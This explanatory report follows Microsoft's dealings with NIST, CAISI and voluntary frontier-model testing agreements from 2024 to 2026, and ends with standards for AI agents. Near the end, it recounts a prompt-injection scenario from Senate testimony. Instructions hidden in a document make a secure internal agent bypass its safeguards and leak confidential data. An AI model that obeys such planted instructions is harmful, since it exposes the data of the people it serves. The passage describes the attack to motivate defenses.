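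NIST's AI Safety Institute also drafted guidance on the misuse of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. The first draft, published in July 2024, recommended voluntary practices developers could use to prevent others from deliberately causing harm with their models, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). In January 2025 the institute published a second draft with more guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain, which the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed. The added guidance fits Microsoft's long-standing view that developers and deployers have different duties, but BSA had also asked for guidance that reflects each organization's role. It is unclear whether Microsoft commented on either draft.

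### The renamed consortium

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader scope, with more emphasis on innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. NIST also reworded the purpose of the consortium's measurement work, from promoting "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" in the 2023 call to promoting "the development and use of AI" in the 2026 announcement. By October 2026, NIST had changed this on the page for applicants to "the development of super intelligence (SI)".

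The consortium now has six task groups:

- Testing and evaluation: preparing a zero draft on how to determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
- Annotation: helping to build a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- Evaluation methods: identifying the gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation and deciding which matter most.
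- BENGAL: working with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on problems such as faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information in language models.
- Documentation: producing templates for describing data sets, models, systems and tests.
- Chemical and biological security: sharing insights on how to measure and evaluate AI in this field, a restart of earlier work.

The work of several groups resembles what Microsoft proposed in 2024. The zero draft is the kind of groundwork for standards that Microsoft had recommended, and it covers whole systems, which Microsoft thought existing tests neglected. The documentation templates are close to the standard information Microsoft wanted about each instrument, and the work on gaps would do part of what it wanted from the catalogue. But NIST's descriptions of the groups do not mention an ontology, criteria for a valid instrument,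 or a list of instruments for federal agencies to use. The chemical and biological group shares knowledge about evaluation, which is less than the joint testing Microsoft had requested.

By the end of 2024, red teaming was one of the consortium's five areas of work, which at least partly met Microsoft's request for a red-teaming community. None of the new groups focuses mainly on red teaming. NIST has also removed red teaming, AI safety, fairness and responsible AI from the list of expertise it seeks on its page for applicants. The page still lists psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, which Microsoft had drawn on in its argument about validity.

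Even the close matches are weak evidence of Microsoft's influence. In November 2023, three months before Microsoft's filing, NIST had listed benchmarks for harmful capabilities, guidance on red teaming and tools for authenticating digital content among the consortium's tasks. Microsoft was often asking for more detail on work that NIST already planned.

Existing members did not have to apply again. The announcement said they must sign an amendment to their agreements, while NIST's formal notice (2026) said only that they "may be asked" to. By late July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements, and it expected work to resume in earnest in August 2026. The amendment also limits what members may say publicly about the consortium. If Microsoft signed, it could say little more than that it was a member, so its silence would not mean it had left.

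MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists Microsoft among the more than 280 organizations in the consortium. That list describes the membership before the change, so it does not show that Microsoft signed the amendment. NIST named no members in its announcement. Microsoft signed a testing agreement earlier the same month, but that agreement is separate and does not show whether the company stayed in the consortium.

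## From safety institute to standards center: Microsoft's position since 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint fits the institute poorly, because the institute had no power to limit what anyone built. It wrote voluntary guidance and tested models under agreements that companies chose to sign.

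CAISI kept most of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of what AI models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and to act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

Many of CAISI's other tasks concerned foreign competition. It was to assess American and adversary AI systems, follow the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors (hidden ways to control or subvert a system) in adversaries' AI. It was also to represent the United States abroad against foreign rules that the department considered burdensome. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

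Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* had reported a different plan, which would have kept "safety" in the name. An early draft of the press release, also reported by Axios, gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Axios thought NIST's resources would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the name, and the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget.

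Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The task list supports MacKenzie's view of the center's work and Carvao's view of its purpose. A developer would have noticed little difference in the testing, but the government now also wanted to use it to track competition with other countries.

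### Brad Smith's answers to the Senate

The best evidence of Microsoft's position at the time is the testimony its president, Brad Smith, gave to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, less than four weeks before the announcement. The hearing was a difficult place to praise NIST's work on AI. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking government testing regimes and guidance documents, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported them, according to the transcript in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). That description fits Microsoft, which had sent NIST 27 recommendations the year before, many of them requests for more guidance.

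In his prepared testimony, *Winning the AI race*, Smith mentioned neither NIST nor the institute. He asked for faster permits for data centers, more training in AI skills, more public research money and looser limits on exports of AI chips to friendly countries. In *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, Lima-Strong (2025) counted him among the witnesses who urged a hands-off approach to AI.

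Smith was more supportive of NIST when senators asked about it directly. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST's help with standards. Smith said yes, as did the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said NIST could help but wasn't necessary. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Smith then added that standards go to NIST "to be adopted", but people do not necessarily create them there first.

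This sums up Microsoft's 2019 position, but it is slightly too simple. NIST sends its zero drafts in the opposite direction, from the agency to the standards bodies, and Microsoft had asked NIST for that kind of groundwork in 2024.

Cantwell asked whether Microsoft supported the work of the AI Safety Institute, and Smith replied in a written answer after the hearing that it supported the work of CAISI, "formerly known as the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The answer is undated, but the new name suggests that he finished it after Lutnick's announcement. He praised the center for promoting reliable AI, setting rigorous safety standards and addressing potential risks, which sounds more like the work of the old institute than the tasks the department had just listed for the center. He did not comment on the new name or on Lutnick's reasons for it. The answer is good evidence that Microsoft supported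 the center's work, but it does not show whether the company welcomed or regretted the change.

Microsoft's requests changed less than the government did. In 2024 it had asked NIST for criteria for judging AI tests and a catalogue of tests that met them. Smith now suggested that NIST develop ways of "evaluating evaluations" and assemble panels of tests that government and industry could use for particular risks. He put more weight on competitiveness, arguing that better tests would speed up adoption while keeping risks down. He also wrote that NIST's priorities reflect the administration's and give industry an important signal, a view that gives Microsoft little reason to break with NIST over a new name.

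Smith also asked Congress to fund NIST. He said Microsoft had urged the White House to invest in the agency too, in the company's comments on what became the July 2025 AI Action Plan. In those comments, Microsoft asked the government to build on existing guidance, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and avoid duplicating it with new policies.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose six member companies include Microsoft, made a similar case in March 2025. Its *FMF Response AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) called the science of AI security and safety "still nascent" and asked the government to keep investing in it. The Forum also thought that NIST and the national laboratories were well placed to improve the measurement science behind AI tests. Microsoft's own request for funding matters more because it came while the administration was proposing cuts.

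### The agreement of May 2026

Microsoft signed its testing agreement with CAISI on May 5, 2026, the same day as Google DeepMind and xAI and more than a year and a half after OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs. Neither NIST nor Microsoft explained the gap when announcing the agreement. Microsoft's business may have been a factor. In his 2025 testimony, Smith listed the developers of frontier (most advanced) models, naming OpenAI, which already had an agreement, first and Microsoft's own models last.

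The agreement covers what Microsoft calls its own frontier models. Its cloud service, Azure, also offers models from companies such as OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Mistral. OpenAI and xAI have agreements with CAISI, but Microsoft's agreement may not cover Meta or Mistral models used through Azure.

NIST and Microsoft stressed different parts of the arrangement. NIST emphasized government evaluation. CAISI tests models before public release, assesses them again afterwards, and does related research. NIST expected the results to lead to voluntary product improvements and to help the government understand where the United States stands in international AI competition. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

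NIST also said that the agreements support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the 2025 task list, under which CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations. NIST had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, so their terms were not quite the same as in 2024.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives more space to research. Microsoft and NIST will improve methods for "adversarial assessments", which probe an AI system for unexpected behavior, ways to misuse it and ways it can fail. Microsoft compared this to stress-testing a car's airbags and brakes. The two will develop shared frameworks, data sets and workflows to make such tests more systematic and easier to reproduce. They will also build on tools from Microsoft's red team for detecting compromised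 models at scale, which could help CAISI's work on backdoors.

In its statement, Microsoft said the work includes testing its frontier models and their safeguards, but did not mention access before release, versions with weaker safeguards, or classified testing. NIST gave those details when describing its agreements with developers in general. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only Microsoft's would think of the work as more a research partnership than an inspection.

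Tests of a model also leave out part of what customers use. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft red-teams both the model and the finished application, because an application can fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss. When CAISI tests a model with its safeguards removed, it can learn what the model could do if misused, but it learns much less about how Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, behaves with its filters on.

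On the same day, Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK research covers high-risk capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft described no research with CAISI on the last of these; CAISI's tasks are more closely tied to national security. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes the British institute as wanting "sustained two-way collaboration" with developers. Natasha Crampton, who had signed the 2024 filing, spoke for Microsoft on both agreements.

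NIST's announcement does not include the text of the agreement with Microsoft. Neither side's announcement specifies how either could end the agreement, whether Microsoft must submit every frontier model, how long before release it must do so, or who decides what to publish. Neither gives a result for a Microsoft model. Microsoft promised to share what it learns "as these partnerships progress", but did not commit to a date or to publishing CAISI's findings.

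### The argument over voluntary testing

The main objection to this arrangement is that it binds nobody. NIST's announcement gives CAISI no power to delay a model's release, even if CAISI finds a serious problem, and describes any resulting changes to products as voluntary. If the results also stay secret, customers cannot tell whether the developer fixed the problem, or whether CAISI tested the model at all.

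Microsoft's best reply is that companies can't do this testing well alone. It said in May 2026 that tests for national security and large-scale public safety risks depend on expertise found only in bodies such as CAISI, its British counterpart and the agencies they work with. It made much the same argument when it asked for joint testing in 2024, and the argument is sound, though limited. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since publishing exactly how a model helped with a weapon would be reckless.

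But the need for expertise is an argument for government involvement in testing, whether voluntary or compulsory. The danger of publishing too much doesn't justify complete secrecy either. CAISI could publish the name of each model it tested, the broad kinds of risk it looked for, and whether the developer made changes, without revealing anything dangerous. A better defense of voluntary testing is that it gives the government quick access to models and keeps developers cooperative. Developers already hand over models with their safeguards removed, and they might do so more grudgingly, and with lawyers involved, if the same officials could block a launch. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it until they know what the testing has changed.

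Commercial pressure may also make the agreements less voluntary than they look. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May agreements were a form of "political insurance" for corporate technology buyers, and that choosing a supplier without favored status at Commerce and NIST was risky, especially for a company that wants federal contracts. If he is right, a large supplier that stayed out would risk losing customers. But working with the center does not guarantee protection. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026 even though the company had been working with the center since 2024, as Patience pointed out.

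The White House's framework for testing frontier models strengthens the objection about secrecy. President Trump signed an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the framework for this voluntary review by its August 1, 2026, deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

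After the White House met with large technology companies on August 4, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would leave out cheaper open models. CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework by September 10.

A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favors large companies, because they had seen the framework while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that know the rules can plan their releases around them. The exemption for cheaper open models weakens this objection, since many small developers may never face a review. But it doesn't help newcomers whose models are expensive enough to face review,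 and it doesn't let the public judge the quality of the reviews.

The framework's secrecy shows that this administration is willing to keep even the rules of voluntary testing private. When NIST drafted the AI RMF, by contrast, anyone could read the drafts and compare them with Microsoft's letters. The secrecy does not prove that CAISI will keep Microsoft's results secret, because the framework is separate from Microsoft's agreement with CAISI.

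Congress could make testing compulsory, and Microsoft's 2025 answers give only a rough idea of what it might accept. Smith agreed that AI needs guardrails to prevent harm and called for "thoughtful, risk-based" ones. On security, he supported voluntary standards and warned against prescriptive requirements. He also wanted Congress to fund NIST's work on testing methods. These answers don't establish his position on a regulator with the power to block a model. He wrote them before the 2026 proposals to create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, and before the House Science Committee advanced its bill to put the center into law, so they shouldn't be read as support for or opposition to any of these measures.

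### Standards for AI agents

Microsoft has been more specific about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as booking travel or handling a company's orders. In 2025, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Smith how to protect them from attack. He wrote that more than 230,000 organizations had already used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build agents and automations, and he described a possible attack. In his example, an attacker hides instructions in a document that a public-facing agent reads. When a company's secure internal agent later interacts with the public one, the hidden instructions can make it bypass its safeguards and leak confidential data. One compromised agent can also cause failures in others, often with no person watching.

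Smith asked the committee to support voluntary, internationally aligned security standards and open protocols for connecting agents. He named Agent2Agent, which lets agents work with each other, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects them to outside tools and data. He also wanted government and industry to share information about threats and rehearse attacks together. These are sensible responses to the attack he described. His request to remove barriers to cloud adoption is harder to separate from Microsoft's interests as one of the largest sellers of cloud services, although he argued that the cloud offers security benefits for agents.

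On November 17, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with organizations from several industries. Companies can observe much of what goes on around an AI model but often can't reconstruct what happened between a request and its result, a problem the initiative addresses. According to AiSeek's summary of the announcement, *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026), Microsoft will expand its part in NIST's initiative on standards for AI agents and contribute its research to it. Microsoft will also develop open standards with more than 40 organizations, including Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars.

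Microsoft wants a record of each agent's work that covers its instructions and permissions, the model it ran on, the information and tools it used, and the actions it took. The company would then compare what the agent's software reported with records that someone else holds, so that it does not rely on the software's reports alone. It also wants customers to be able to keep these records when they switch to another model or provider. Microsoft plans to build the results into its own products, including Copilot.

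Under the division of labor Microsoft has preferred since 2019, companies develop much of the material and NIST provides a place to turn it into standards. This has advantages for Microsoft, which sells the platforms that many of these agents run on and would benefit if the common record format suited its products. Letting customers take their records elsewhere would weaken that advantage, if Microsoft follows through. The announcement describes plans rather than a finished standard, and it does not specify what Microsoft has contributed to NIST's agent work so far.
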